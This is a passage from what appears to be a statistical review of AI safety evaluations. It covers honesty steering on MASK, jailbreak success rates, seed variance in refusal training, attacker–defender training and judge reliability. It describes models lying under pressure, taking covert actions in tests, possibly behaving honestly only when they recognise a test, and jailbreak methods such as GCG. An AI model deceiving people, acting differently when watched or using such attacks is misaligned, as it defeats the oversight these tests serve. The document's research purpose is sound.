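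Wang and colleagues found that steering, by adding an honesty direction to a middle layer, helped in their five settings, but less than simple prompts and fine-tuning did. They derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting answers and caution that the technique might do better with more development. Herbster and colleagues, who used 50 training scenarios and searched for the best layer, attribute much of the disagreement over steering to such choices. Their large gain on MASK supports this explanation, particularly because the steering direction did not come from MASK. But they tested Llama and Qwen models, while Wang and colleagues tested Claude, so the choice of model could also matter.

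### A failure rate close to zero

Honesty and safety training sometimes reduces failures to a few percent or less, and papers then tend to report the reduction as a ratio, such as 20-fold. The evidence for the size of that ratio is much weaker than the evidence that failures fell.

Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond to a jailbreak as it would to the same request without the jailbreak. This is a refusal method, though they used the same training against sycophancy. On 1,068 prompts from ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests, attack success fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, or from 724 harmful answers to 31.

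The exact 95% interval for a rate consists of every true rate that would not make the observed count surprisingly high or low. For 31 failures in 1,068, it runs from 2.0% to 4.1%. The gain is

(724 − 31) / 1,068 = 64.9 points, with a standard error of 1.5 points

The gain is 43 standard errors, and its 95% interval runs from 61.9 to 67.9 points. The ratio of the two rates is 724/31, or 23.4. For ratios, statisticians calculate the standard error on a logarithmic scale:

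standard error of log ratio = √(1/31 − 1/1,068 + 1/724 − 1/1,068) = 0.178

Multiplying and dividing 23.4 by e^(1.96 × 0.178), or 1.42, gives an interval from 16-fold to 33-fold. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the term 1/31. The 724 earlier failures contribute very little, so running the untreated model on more prompts would barely narrow the interval.

When the final rate is below 1%, a gain can be clearly real while the proportional reduction remains very uncertain. Suppose a model takes covert actions in 100 of 1,000 test runs before training and 4 of 1,000 afterwards. The gain of 9.6 points is about 10 standard errors, too large to be plausibly due to chance. The exact confidence interval for the final rate of 0.4% runs from 0.1% to 1.0%. The reduction is 25-fold, with an interval from about 9-fold to 68-fold. Two more covert actions after training would have made it 17-fold,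 so a couple of mistakes by the judge would noticeably change the reported reduction.

When failures are rare, the relative standard error of a measured failure rate is roughly 1/√k, where k is the number of failures. With 4 failures it is 50%, regardless of the number of runs. To estimate a failure rate of 0.4% to within a fifth of its value with 95% confidence, testers would need about 96 failures, which would take about 24,000 runs.

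One thousand runs are enough to tell whether the training helped. But a company that saw four covert actions in those runs and expects a million similar tasks would predict anywhere from about 1,000 to 10,000 covert actions. This range assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the real tasks. If all four covert actions came from one scenario, the rate would depend mostly on how often that scenario comes up.

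### Gains from greater ability

A model that knows more gives fewer false answers, even if it is no more willing to say what it believes. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy on MASK's neutral questions rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while the honesty score fell (−0.60). They argue that scores on benchmarks such as TruthfulQA mainly reflect knowledge, though developers often present them as evidence of honesty.

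Differences in knowledge matter more for comparisons between models than for most of the methods in the table, which add little or no knowledge. Li and colleagues found that a classifier reading LLaMA 7B's activations was about 40 percentage points more accurate at identifying true answers than the model was at producing them, so the model already contained information that ITI could draw on. Wang and colleagues allowed no training on the test tasks, which makes newly learned facts an unlikely explanation for their gains.

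More capable models can also score as less sycophantic, because a model that is better at answering the questions is less likely to pick the user's wrong answer. Irpan and colleagues therefore also tested their models on the same MMLU questions without the user's remark. BCT, which trains models to give the same answers with the remark as without it, raised MMLU accuracy by about two standard errors on two 27-billion-parameter models. With the sample size implied by the published intervals, that is around one point, too little to account for a 15-point drop in sycophancy like the one on Gemma 2 2B.

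Comparing a gap with its uncertainty can also affect which version of a method looks best. Irpan and colleagues tested ACT on all layers and on only the second half of the layers, using a score that combines resistance to sycophancy with MMLU accuracy. ACT scored 0.612 (interval 0.604 to 0.620) on all layers and 0.600 (0.592 to 0.608) on the second half. They point out that 0.600 lies outside the first interval, but the gap should be compared with the standard error of the difference, which is about 0.006. The gap is then 2.1 standard errors, only just significant. The second-half version also did slightly better on MMLU.

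StTP gave the largest MASK gain in the table, but on Llama its honesty steering lowered scores on tests of general ability, while StMP preserved them better. Herbster and colleagues also steered the impostors in *Among Us*, a game in which secret impostors must deceive the other players. This raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with StTP and to 80% with StMP. Because steering can reduce general ability, the impostors may have lost more often partly because they played worse, not only because they lied less.

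### Gains from saying less

MASK's honesty score counts evasive answers as successes, along with any item on which the model shows no consistent belief, so a model can score well without answering honestly. Llama 2 7B scores 78.5%, although it gives an explicitly honest answer on only 27.5% of items. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models tested, lies on 13.1% of items, half as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but is explicitly honest on only 13.9%.

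Ren and colleagues' four gains, of 6.6 to 13.1 points, use this score. In principle, each could consist entirely of lies that became evasions. Herbster and colleagues' gain on MASK has the same weakness, since they evidently used the same measure. Their untreated score of 53.6% is close to the 55.1% of items on which Ren and colleagues found that the model did not lie, and far from the 24.7% on which it was explicitly honest. To account for models that know too little to lie, Ren and colleagues also calculate a version of the score that leaves out items on which the model has no consistent belief, but it still counts evasions as successes. Reporting the share of honest answers alongside the share of lies would show how much of each gain came from evasions. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety report on a coding model, distinguishes honest answers, lies and evasions.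 It gives honesty scores with 95% intervals, and most of the models it compares score around 45%.

Other tests are less vulnerable to this problem. TruthfulQA's main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, so a model that is truthful 90% of the time but informative only half the time scores 45%. In Herbster and colleagues' own test of 112 scenarios, the model has to disclose a specific mistake it made earlier, and leaving it out counts as dishonest. All their steering methods improved honesty on this test too, so the gain on MASK is less likely to be mere evasion.

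In three of Wang and colleagues' settings, a model that refuses to answer gets no credit, because it has to solve the mathematics problem, choose the right option or reveal its hidden goal. In the other two, the judge only looks for false statements, so a refusal could count as honest.

### Gains from recognising the test

A model might also behave honestly because the prompt looks like a test. Ren and colleagues tried to make this less likely in MASK by having people write the pressure prompts by hand and by avoiding obvious fiction, trivial falsehoods and names such as "ABC Company".

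Models may still recognise the prompts as tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) measures how often models mention that they are being tested, using MASK as an example of test-like input and WildChat, a collection of real conversations, as the contrast. The study does not use MASK's honesty labels, so it cannot show whether models that notice the test lie less. Herbster and colleagues name evaluation awareness as a subject for future work.

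Honesty training could strengthen this effect by teaching a model what pressure prompts look like. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that part of their training data resembles MASK, but their other four settings look quite different. One direct control is to count how often the model mentions a test before and after training, then compare the gains on prompts where it does and prompts where it doesn't. This would catch only part of the effect, because models can notice a test without mentioning it.

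### Whether the model was lying to begin with

Another difficulty is that models trained to lie may come to believe their false answers. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. *Did you lie?*, a study by Cooney, Africa and Irving from the UK's AI Security Institute, examined seven families of such models and found, for most, only limited evidence that they hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. If a model believes its false answer, a method that corrects the answer changes the model's belief without making it more honest.

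Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the password setting. When they continued the conversation with a simulated user, the models admitted that 77% of their wrong solutions were wrong, but also called 40% of their correct solutions wrong. The admissions are therefore only moderate evidence that the models knew which solutions were wrong. In the hidden-goal setting, Wang and colleagues are unsure how well the model understands its own goal and what the highest achievable score is. The two settings with the public Claude model don't depend on trained lies, and the paper's best method reached a high honesty rate in both.

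## Experiments that repeat training with new seeds

The effect-to-error ratios in the tables for refusal and honesty methods don't account for variation between training runs. A team that applies a method once can't tell whether a second attempt with the same data and settings would have scored 2 points higher or 5 points lower. To find out, the team would have to train the same model several times, changing only the seed.

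### 150 models with the same safety training

Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public collection of models pretrained on 25 data recipes, each a body of text with its own sources and filtering. For every recipe, the collection has three base models of 1 billion parameters, pretrained with different seeds. They gave all 75 base models the same further training, first on example answers that include refusals and then with DPO. They ran this training twice on each base model, using a second seed that changed only the order of the training examples, and so produced 150 models.

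Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and the classifier WildGuard labelled every answer as a refusal or not. A model's score is its average rate of non-refusal, so a lower score is safer.

After a correction for the judge's mistakes, the data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in these scores (95% interval 12% to 70%). The base model within a recipe accounted for 32% (16% to 59%) and the seed of the further training for 19% (11% to 37%), so about half of the variance came from chance in training. The intervals are wide because there are only 25 recipes. The shares depend on the judge, and with Qwen3Guard, another classifier, the data recipe's share is only 23%.

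The spread in percentage points is more useful for judging a gain. On WildGuard's uncorrected scale, the standard deviation was 3.5 points between data recipes, 2.7 between base models from the same recipe, and 2.1 between repeats of the further training. Randomness in the answers added only 0.15 points, because each score averages about 64,000 answers. A single model therefore estimates the average for its recipe with a standard error of

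√(2.7² + 2.1² + 0.15²) = 3.4 points

Chang and colleagues report a standard error of 3.44, calculated from unrounded figures, with an interval from 2.96 to 3.88. The standard error falls to 1.99 with three base models per recipe, each given the further training once.

An error of 3.44 points is about as large as the differences between the recipes. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of two recipes and checked whether the safer model came from the recipe with the safer average across all six of its models. The two rankings disagreed in 23.4% of comparisons, and in 14.8% when the recipes were at least 2 points apart. They disagreed in 45% of comparisons between the most similar recipes, close to the 50% expected by chance, and in 0.6% between the most different.

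### A yardstick for training noise

The difference in score between two independently trained models has a standard deviation of √2 × 3.44, or 4.9 points. If two laboratories each pretrained a model on the same data and gave it the same safety training, the two models' scores would differ by more than 4.9 points about a third of the time, purely by chance.

Most papers on alignment methods avoid part of this noise because they apply both methods to the same public model. Only the further training differs, so the standard deviation of the difference is √2 × 2.1, or 3.0 points. Comparing one method with the untreated model involves only one new training run, so the standard deviation is 2.1 points. The last column of the table gives the minimum detectable effect with unlimited prompts, which is 2.8 times the standard deviation.

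| What the paper compares, with one training run per method | Standard deviation from training | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| A treated model and the untreated model it came from | 2.1 | 5.9 |
| Two methods on the same base model | 3.0 | 8.3 |
| Two methods on separately pretrained base models | 4.9 | 13.6 |

The middle row assumes that a base model raises or lowers the scores of both methods equally, which may not be true. Chang and colleagues retrained some of their base models with different public safety data and compared the non-refusal rates prompt by prompt. The rates correlated at 0.56 between two models with the same base model but different safety data, and at 0.81 between two models with different base models but the same safety data. Much of a base model's weakness to particular jailbreaks therefore depends on the safety data it later receives. These correlations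 reflect which prompts succeed, not how many, so they can't show whether the assumption holds. But if a new method beats a rival on one base model, part of the lead may be specific to that base model. For a claim about base models in general, the right figure is probably between 3.0 and 4.9 points.

The standard deviations from this experiment could be too large for other papers, for two reasons. First, WildGuard counts many refusals as compliance. It puts the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, while hand-labelled samples imply 27.8%. Correcting for this would shrink the standard deviations by about half, to 2.6 points for separately trained models and 1.6 for two methods on one base model. Most papers report uncorrected scores, but scores from a judge that makes fewer of these errors would vary less. Second, scores vary most near 50%. A harmful-answer rate of 1%, for example, can't fall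 by 3 points.

On MASK, the honesty prompt beat LoRRA by 5.6 points on Llama 2 7B but trailed it by 4.3 on Llama 2 13B. The prompt needs no training, so only LoRRA's two runs add training noise. If each run varied by the yardstick's 2.1 points, the swing of 9.9 points would still be 2.9 times its standard error, which also includes uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Training noise of that size is therefore unlikely to explain the reversal, although nobody has measured how much LoRRA's MASK score varies between training runs.

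### One model, three orders of the training data

The average over 3,212 jailbreaks doesn't show how much scores on individual benchmarks vary. To check their procedure, Chang and colleagues also trained OLMo 2 1B, a public model from the research institute Ai2. They ran DPO three times on one copy that had finished the first stage of further training, using a different seed each time to change only the order of the examples. The table gives the percentage of prompts each version refused. SORRY-Bench contains unsafe requests, and OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that look harmful. The rows for XSTest and WildJailbreak mix harmful and harmless prompts.

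| Benchmark | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Range in points, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 91.2 | 88.3 | 89.9 | 3 |
| HarmBench, requests without jailbreaks | 64.6 | 61.6 | 62.8 | 3 |
| XSTest | 40.5 | 38.2 | 37.2 | 3 |
| SORRY-Bench | 71.6 | 67.4 | 70.1 | 4 |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | 55.6 | 49.9 | 50.9 | 6 |
| WildJailbreak | 52.9 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 6 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 37.3 | 29.7 | 30.9 | 8 |

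The first seed produced the highest refusal rate on all seven benchmarks. A paper that trained each model once and happened to draw that seed for its own method could report a better score on every set of harmful requests. The agreement between benchmarks would look like strong confirmation, even though all the scores came from the same lucky training run. The OR-Bench-Hard results would give some warning, since the same model also refused 6 to 8 points more of the harmless requests.

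The spread on StrongREJECT, where about 10% of answers are not refusals, is less than half the spread on WildJailbreak, where about 50% are not refusals. This fits the expectation that training noise shrinks as failures become rare.

Fixing the seed makes this kind of training nearly repeatable. When Chang and colleagues reran the DPO stage with the first seed, no benchmark score changed by more than 1.6 points. The small remaining differences come from rounding in the graphics processors. A published seed therefore helps others reproduce a particular model, but it doesn't show how well the method works with other seeds.

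Fixing the seed does not make pretraining reproducible. Chang and colleagues pretrained one DataDecide model two more times with its original seed. The weights of such runs already differ after the first of about 69,000 steps. After safety training, the prompt-by-prompt correlation between models from these reruns and models from the original run was about 0.84, only slightly above the 0.81 for different seeds and far below the 0.98 for models that share a single pretraining run.

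### Seeds and fine-tuning on harmless data

Safety scores can also change when a user fine-tunes a model for an ordinary purpose. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on Dolly and Alpaca, two collections of everyday instructions, after removing safety-related questions. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five seeds, saved a copy after each of five passes through the data, and tested every copy on SORRY-Bench's 440 unsafe requests.

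Fine-tuning made the models comply with more unsafe requests in every combination and with every seed, but the size of the increase varied between seeds. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through Dolly complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another, a gap of about 40 requests.

That gap is compatible with the spread that Chang and colleagues found. Their spread appears to come from tests in which the models chose words partly at random, so it includes noise in the answers. With 440 prompts and a rate near 78%, that noise has a standard deviation of at most 2.0 points. Combining it with the 2.1 points from training gives a standard deviation of 2.9 points, and the highest and lowest of five such scores would typically be 6.8 points apart. It is therefore unsurprising that the largest range among 20 combinations of model, data and number of passes is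 9 points.

Variation between seeds obscured small effects more than large ones. Fraser and colleagues also tested whether more random answers are more harmful. For the Llama models, average harmfulness over five seeds was always higher at the more random setting, but the ranges overlapped so much that a team using one seed might have concluded the opposite. By contrast, when they trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions instead of human-written ones, harmfulness was much lower for both collections. They concluded that new content in the training data weakens refusals more than the fine-tuning process itself does.

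### A defence trained against a moving attacker

DACE shows how the yardstick applies to a method paper. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, train two language models in turn, an attacker that rewrites harmful requests and a defender that should refuse them. In such contests, the attacker tends to settle on a few tricks that work, and the defender then forgets how to resist older ones. DACE therefore sorts attacks into a grid of 12 kinds of harm by 10 styles and rewards the attacker for using neglected cells. It also stores successful attacks and keeps an estimate of how dangerous each one still is:

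estimated danger = (1 + successes) / (2 + successes + failures)

The counts fade over time, so old evidence matters less as the defender changes. For each round of training, DACE draws a random value from each estimate's probability distribution and replays the attacks with the highest values. This favours attacks known to be dangerous but also gives those whose danger is uncertain a chance of being replayed.

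The best alternative to DACE is MAGIC, an earlier method that also trains an attacker and a defender together. The next table gives the attack success rates on WildJailbreak's harmful prompts. The first ratio divides DACE's lead over MAGIC by the standard error from the choice of prompts, assuming the test used all 2,000 harmful prompts in the evaluation set. The second ratio also includes 3.0 points of training noise in the divisor.

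| Base model | Untreated | MAGIC | DACE | Lead of DACE | Ratio, prompts only | Ratio, prompts and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.1 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 12.3 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 58.3 | 7.6 | 7.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.9 | 14.7 | 11.8 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 0.9 |

DACE's gains over the untreated models are between 51 and 63 points, too large for any plausible amount of training noise to produce. The 13-point lead on the smaller Qwen model also remains significant when training noise is included. The 2.9-point lead on Llama is clearly significant with 2,000 prompts, but a second training run of either method could easily eliminate it. Even if training noise at these low failure rates were half as large, at 1.5 points, the lead would be only 1.6 times its uncertainty.

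Yu and colleagues also tested the defenders on HarmBench under six conditions, five automated attacks and a baseline without rewriting. DACE beat MAGIC in all six on all three base models, by an average of 4.3 points on Qwen 7B, 6.9 on Qwen 14B and 11.3 on Llama. Averaging over the conditions reduces the noise from prompts but not the noise from training, because the same trained model faces all six. If training noise gives each lead a standard deviation of 3.0 points, the leads are 1.4, 2.3 and 3.8 standard deviations. Each base model required a new training run, so the three leads together are much better evidence than any one of them. Their mean is 7.5 points, and training noise would give that mean a standard deviation of 3.0/√3, or 1.7 points.

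The differences in side effects are much smaller. The share of XSTest's harmless prompts that DACE's models answered was unchanged on Qwen 7B and fell by 1.6 points on Qwen 14B and 1.4 on Llama. Chang and colleagues' figures imply a standard deviation of about 1.9 points on such prompts between repeats of the further training. Their models refused far more harmless requests, so the true spread here is probably smaller. But the small number of prompts adds about 2.5 points of error to any comparison between two models. DACE answered 3.2 points more of the harmless XSTest prompts than MAGIC on Qwen 14B and 3.8 points fewer on Llama. Neither difference is distinguishable from noise, so the data don't show whether DACE over-refuses more or less than MAGIC.

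These ratios may be somewhat too favorable to DACE. The yardstick covers only variation from the order of the examples, while in DACE the models also write their own training data, so a small early difference can change every later round. Such training can also shift a lot within a run. The average success of MAGIC's attacker against four outside models fell from 43.9% at step 150 to 14.3% at step 300. Yu and colleagues followed the same test protocol as the MAGIC paper, but they took MAGIC's scores from that paper instead of training it again, so the comparison relies on one published run of MAGIC.

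### A defence with two training runs behind every score

Some defences have to withstand further training, so testing them takes two training runs, each of which depends on a seed. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) proposes BECON, which aims to make a released model hard to fine-tune for harmful purposes. To test such a defence, researchers first train it into the model. They then fine-tune the model on harmful data, as an attacker would, and measure how harmful it has become.

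Earlier work on this problem looked at the curvature of the harmful training loss, which an attacker tries to reduce. Training can be slow if the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. The condition number κ measures this difference as the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Under idealised assumptions, the squared distance to the attacker's best solution is multiplied by at most (1 − 1/κ) at each step. A large κ therefore allows slow progress, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that it doesn't guarantee it, because the formula is only an upper bound on the remaining distance. The attacker can still advance quickly if the loss is steep near the released weights.

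BECON therefore also tries to flatten the harmful loss around those weights. For a small training step of length ρ in the steepest direction,

reduction in harmful loss ≈ ρ × gradient norm

where the gradient norm measures how steep the loss is. Keeping it small means that each early step gains the attacker little. But the formula describes only the neighbourhood of the released model. An attacker with another order of examples or another learning rate soon leaves that neighbourhood by a different path, and one attack may get through where another stalled.

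Suppose that repeating the defence and repeating the attack each changes the final score by 2.1 points. A comparison between BECON and RepNoise, an earlier defence that tries to remove harmful knowledge or make it hard to relearn, would involve four training runs. The difference would have a standard deviation of

√(4 × 2.1²) = 4.2 points

Repeating the attack five times on each defended model would lower this to 3.3 points. More repeats could not bring it below 3.0, because each defence method would still have been run only once.

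The average over attack seeds may also be the wrong figure to report. Nguyen and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the fine-tuning settings within a training budget. That attacker can try several seeds and keep the most harmful model. With a standard deviation of 2.1 points, the most harmful of five models is on average 2.4 points more harmful than a typical one. In Fraser and colleagues' extreme case, the attacker would keep the model that complied with 82% of unsafe requests, and a defender who had tested only the seed that gave 73% would have underestimated the compliance rate by 9 points. For this kind of defence, a table should give the worst attack run beside the average.

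### What repeated training costs

The main argument against using many seeds is the computing time required. Chang and colleagues used 11,397 hours of computing on H200 graphics processors for their whole study. Pretraining one 1-billion-parameter model took about 745 hours, and one round of further training took about 30. Larger models take far more computing time. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models, each of which took about 15,000 hours on A100 processors, an older type.

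Small budgets can also limit how often researchers repeat training. Fraser and colleagues paid OpenAI $37.95 to fine-tune GPT-4o mini once on Dolly and $17.42 to do so once on Alpaca, and they compared different seeds only on Alpaca, which was cheaper. Partway through, OpenAI warned them that their test prompts appeared to break its rules on political campaigning, and they dropped ten prompts. They also acknowledge the environmental impact of repeated training.

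A second argument is that a fixed budget might be better spent on one run on each of five models, to see whether a method works more widely, than on five runs of one model, to see how stable the method is on that model. Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to keep this trade-off in mind. They consider some estimate of uncertainty necessary whenever a paper claims that one model is safer or one method more effective than another.

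The objection that repeating training takes too much compute is strongest for pretraining, which most alignment papers don't involve. The next table gives the compute needed to compare two methods on the same 1-billion-parameter base model, with k training runs per method and about 30 processor-hours per run. The minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × 2.1 × √(2/k), again assuming unlimited prompts.

| Runs per method | Processor-hours for both methods | Standard deviation of the difference | Minimum detectable effect |
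|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 3.0 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 180 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 300 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 600 | 0.9 | 2.6 |

Three runs of each method give most of the benefit of repeating training. Ten runs of each take less compute than pretraining one model, but would probably be too few to detect a true lead of 1 or 2 points. A lead that small may not be worth establishing, since a developer who trains once could lose it to an unlucky seed.

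A gain as large as 50 points over an untreated model needs only one run, so researchers can use the extra runs for the comparison with the best rival method. They can also use a published estimate of the spread between seeds, based on many models. Even if it comes from a slightly different set-up, it is a useful check when three runs give suspiciously similar scores.

Testing a method on a new base model also repeats the training, because each base model needs its own run. If a method beats its rival on six different models, luck with the seed is unlikely to explain all six wins, provided the researchers report every model they tried. For estimating the average of a data recipe, Chang and colleagues found that two base models with one round of further training each gave a standard error of 2.43 points, compared with 2.93 for one base model with four rounds. The intervals overlap, but the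 first design needs half as many rounds. When several base models are public, a researcher who wants a general conclusion should usually add a model before adding a seed.

### From small models to large ones

The yardstick comes from models with 1 billion parameters, far smaller than most commercial ones. Chang and colleagues repeated part of the study at 150 million and 300 million. At all three sizes, two models from the same pretraining run had nearly the same weak points, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99, while models from different runs correlated at only 0.77 to 0.81. This suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on size among these models, but it may not hold for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. The pattern also concerns which jailbreaks succeed.

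The spread in points could be smaller, because larger models often refuse more reliably and scores near zero have less room to vary. ThinkSafe hints at this, since retraining with WildGuard's filter changed its scores by at most 1.0 point, well below the yardstick of 2.1 points. But the spread could also be larger, because newer methods often use reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, which adds a source of randomness that the yardstick doesn't include.

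Researchers who compare two methods on one public model could measure the spread they need at 7 or 70 billion parameters without repeating pretraining. They need only the part that comes from fine-tuning, which is 2.1 points in the yardstick, and they could measure it by repeating their own fine-tuning three to five times. Chang and colleagues stopped at 1 billion parameters because their question required several pretraining runs on the same data.

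## Experiments that repeat the answers, the attacks and the judging

Retesting a trained model takes far less compute than retraining it. Researchers can keep the weights and prompts fixed and sample new answers, rerun the attack or repeat the judging. If the score changes by as much as a claimed gain, variation in measurement alone could explain that gain.

### New answers from the same model

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, without jailbreaks, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 (greedy decoding) to 1. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The table gives the percentage of requests whose answers did not all get the same label.

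| Model | Five answers, temperature 0 | Five answers, temperature 1 | All 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 22.8 | 26.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 18.4 | 27.7 |

Labels flipped even at temperature 0. Llama gave five identical texts for 73% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 did so for only 18%. The texts probably varied because of rounding in the graphics processors. Some flips came from the judge, which gave mixed labels for nine of the 154 requests where Qwen 2.5 gave the same text all five times.

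Many flips were between a refusal and a partial answer, a distinction that most benchmarks don't make. The average share of requests with a flip falls from 24.9% to 11.4% if partial answers count as refusals, and to 17.8% if they count as compliance. Flips were more common on topics where the rules are unclear. Fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed for 89% of the requests about copyrighted text, 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm.

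For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that single answers agreed with the majority label of all 20 answers 92.5% of the time. Agreement rose to 95.1% for the majority of three answers and 97.8% for the majority of ten. When he fixed the temperature and compared single answers with the majority of five seeds instead, they agreed 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures slightly overstate agreement, because the single answer is also counted in the majority.

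### Why flips partly cancel in an average

Larsen warns that testers with different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model. That can easily happen on a single request, but it is much less likely for a score that averages hundreds of them. Some prompts flip towards harm while others flip away from it. If prompt i has a chance pᵢ of producing a harmful answer, new answers to the same n prompts move the score by

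standard deviation = √(average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / n)

Suppose a model always gives the same result on 300 of 400 prompts and has an independent 50% chance of giving a harmful answer on each of the other 100. A quarter of the benchmark is then as unstable as it can be. Those 100 prompts produce 50 harmful answers on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so the standard deviation of the score over all 400 prompts is only 1.25 percentage points.

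Larsen reports how often labels flip but not how much the average score changes, though his agreement figure limits how large that change can be. If a single answer differs from the majority 7.5% of the time, the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) can't exceed 0.075, so the standard deviation of the average score on 400 prompts is at most 1.4 points.

The cancellation works only if the prompts flip independently. A new training seed can push many prompts in the same direction, which is why retraining moved the scores of Chang and colleagues' models by 2.1 points, while generating new answers moved them by only 0.15. Flips also don't cancel if one harmful answer among several makes a prompt count as a failure. An attacker who can retry also needs only one harmful answer. Larsen found 454 combinations of model and request with at least one compliant answer in 20. For the median combination, an attacker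 would need about two tries to get a compliant answer.

### Noise from answers and noise from questions

If one model beats another by a few points, new answers and new questions could each change the result. Wang separates the two in paired comparisons on n questions, with k answers from each model to each question:

variance of the difference = (Q + (A₁ + A₂) / k) / n

Q measures how much the true gap between the models varies from question to question. A₁ and A₂ measure the randomness in each model's answers. Pairing reduces Q but not A₁ or A₂, because each model generates its answers separately. Across many benchmarks, Wang found that the noise from answers was usually larger than the noise from questions.

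Drawing several answers per problem can therefore make a paired comparison much more sensitive. HumanEval has 164 programming problems. For two models that solve about half of them, Wang calculates that an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem needs a gap of 11 points to reach significance. Either pairing or averaging over many answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

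All of Wang's data come from tests of correct answers, and repeating answers may help less in safety tests. Three quarters of Larsen's requests never flipped between refusal and compliance, so refusals may contain less answer noise. An alignment method can also change which prompts a model fails on, so comparing the model before and after would leave more question noise than comparing two similar models. On one of Wang's benchmarks, question noise was larger than answer noise at a low temperature.

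Researchers can estimate answer noise by drawing a few answers to each prompt, but they should compare the answers within each prompt. Wang shows that the spread of five overall scores is a very poor estimate of this noise. In his example with 100 questions, the estimate from comparing answers within each question has a variance 500 times smaller.

### Running the attack again

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, ran the same automated attack three times, with different seeds, on JailbreakBench's 100 requests. The target, Vicuna 7B, has weak safety training and had no added defences. The attack succeeded in 74% of attempts. For each pair of runs, Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated the correlation φ between the two lists of successes and failures, which is 1 for identical lists and about 0 for unrelated ones. The three values were 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, with a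 mean of 0.620.

If both runs succeed on 74% of requests, the share of requests whose result changes between them is

2 × 0.74 × 0.26 × (1 − 0.62) = 14.6%

So about 15 requests in 100 broke the model in one run but not the other. If changes in the two directions are equally likely, the difference between two attack success rates for the same model has a standard deviation of √14.6, or 3.8 points.

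Most of this variation comes from the attack itself. When Alotaibi and Ahmed graded identical answers twice, the two sets of labels correlated at 0.926. This somewhat overstates the consistency of a single grading, because each label was a majority vote over several gradings. Two single gradings of the same answer disagreed 4.7% of the time. The answers also added some noise, since 6.3% of them changed when the researchers sent the model identical prompts again with greedy decoding.

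Alotaibi and Ahmed examined whether seven safeguards fail on the same requests. Excluding the strongest safeguard, the results for pairs of safeguards correlated at 0.585 on average. Two runs with no safeguard correlated about as strongly, at 0.620, so the correlation between safeguards is not good evidence of a shared weakness. This comparison changed the paper's main conclusion.

In the same reruns, a guard model, which is a kind of filter, lowered attack success from 74% to 3%. Another defence, which sends several slightly altered copies of the prompt to the model and takes a vote, lowered it to 65%. Over three runs, 43 attempts succeeded only without this second defence and 15 only with it, for an effect-to-error ratio of 28/√58, or 3.7. With a single run of 100 requests, the expected ratio would have been 2.1, and the chance of a significant result would have been little better than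 even. Because the three runs used the same requests, the ratio of 3.7 rules out luck with the attack but is weaker evidence that the defence would help on other requests. The other five safeguards made no detectable difference, leaving the rate between 72% and 75%.

Switching to a different attack changed the success rate far more than rerunning the first one did. The second kind of attack succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the computing budget, compared with 3% for the first. Technical settings also affect the success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable choices of chat format, numerical precision and character filter, and it succeeded between 71% and 85% of the time. Without a system message, the rate was 47%. More runs in any one set-up would not reveal these differences.

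### Asking the judge again

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested judges that read the record of an agent's actions and decide whether it broke a written safety policy. The researchers sent each prompt three times to each of five judges at temperature 0. The rate at which two verdicts on the same case differed ranged from 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 6.8% for GPT-5.4 mini.

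If a share d of results changes between two repeats, and the changes are independent, this variation alone gives a score on n prompts a standard deviation of √(d / 2n). The next table applies this formula to a benchmark of 400 prompts.

| Repeated step | Study | Results that change between two repeats | Standard deviation of the score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers of Llama 3.1 8B, all temperatures | Larsen | at most 15% | at most 1.4 |
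| Attack, with new answers and labels | Alotaibi and Ahmed | 15% | 1.4 |
| One judge's labels | Alotaibi and Ahmed | 4.7% | 0.8 |
| Five judges' verdicts on agents | Weng and colleagues | 0.7% to 6.8% | 0.3 to 0.9 |

The ordinary standard error over prompts already includes all the noise from the answers, the attacks and the judging. Repeating these steps lets researchers reduce that part of the error.

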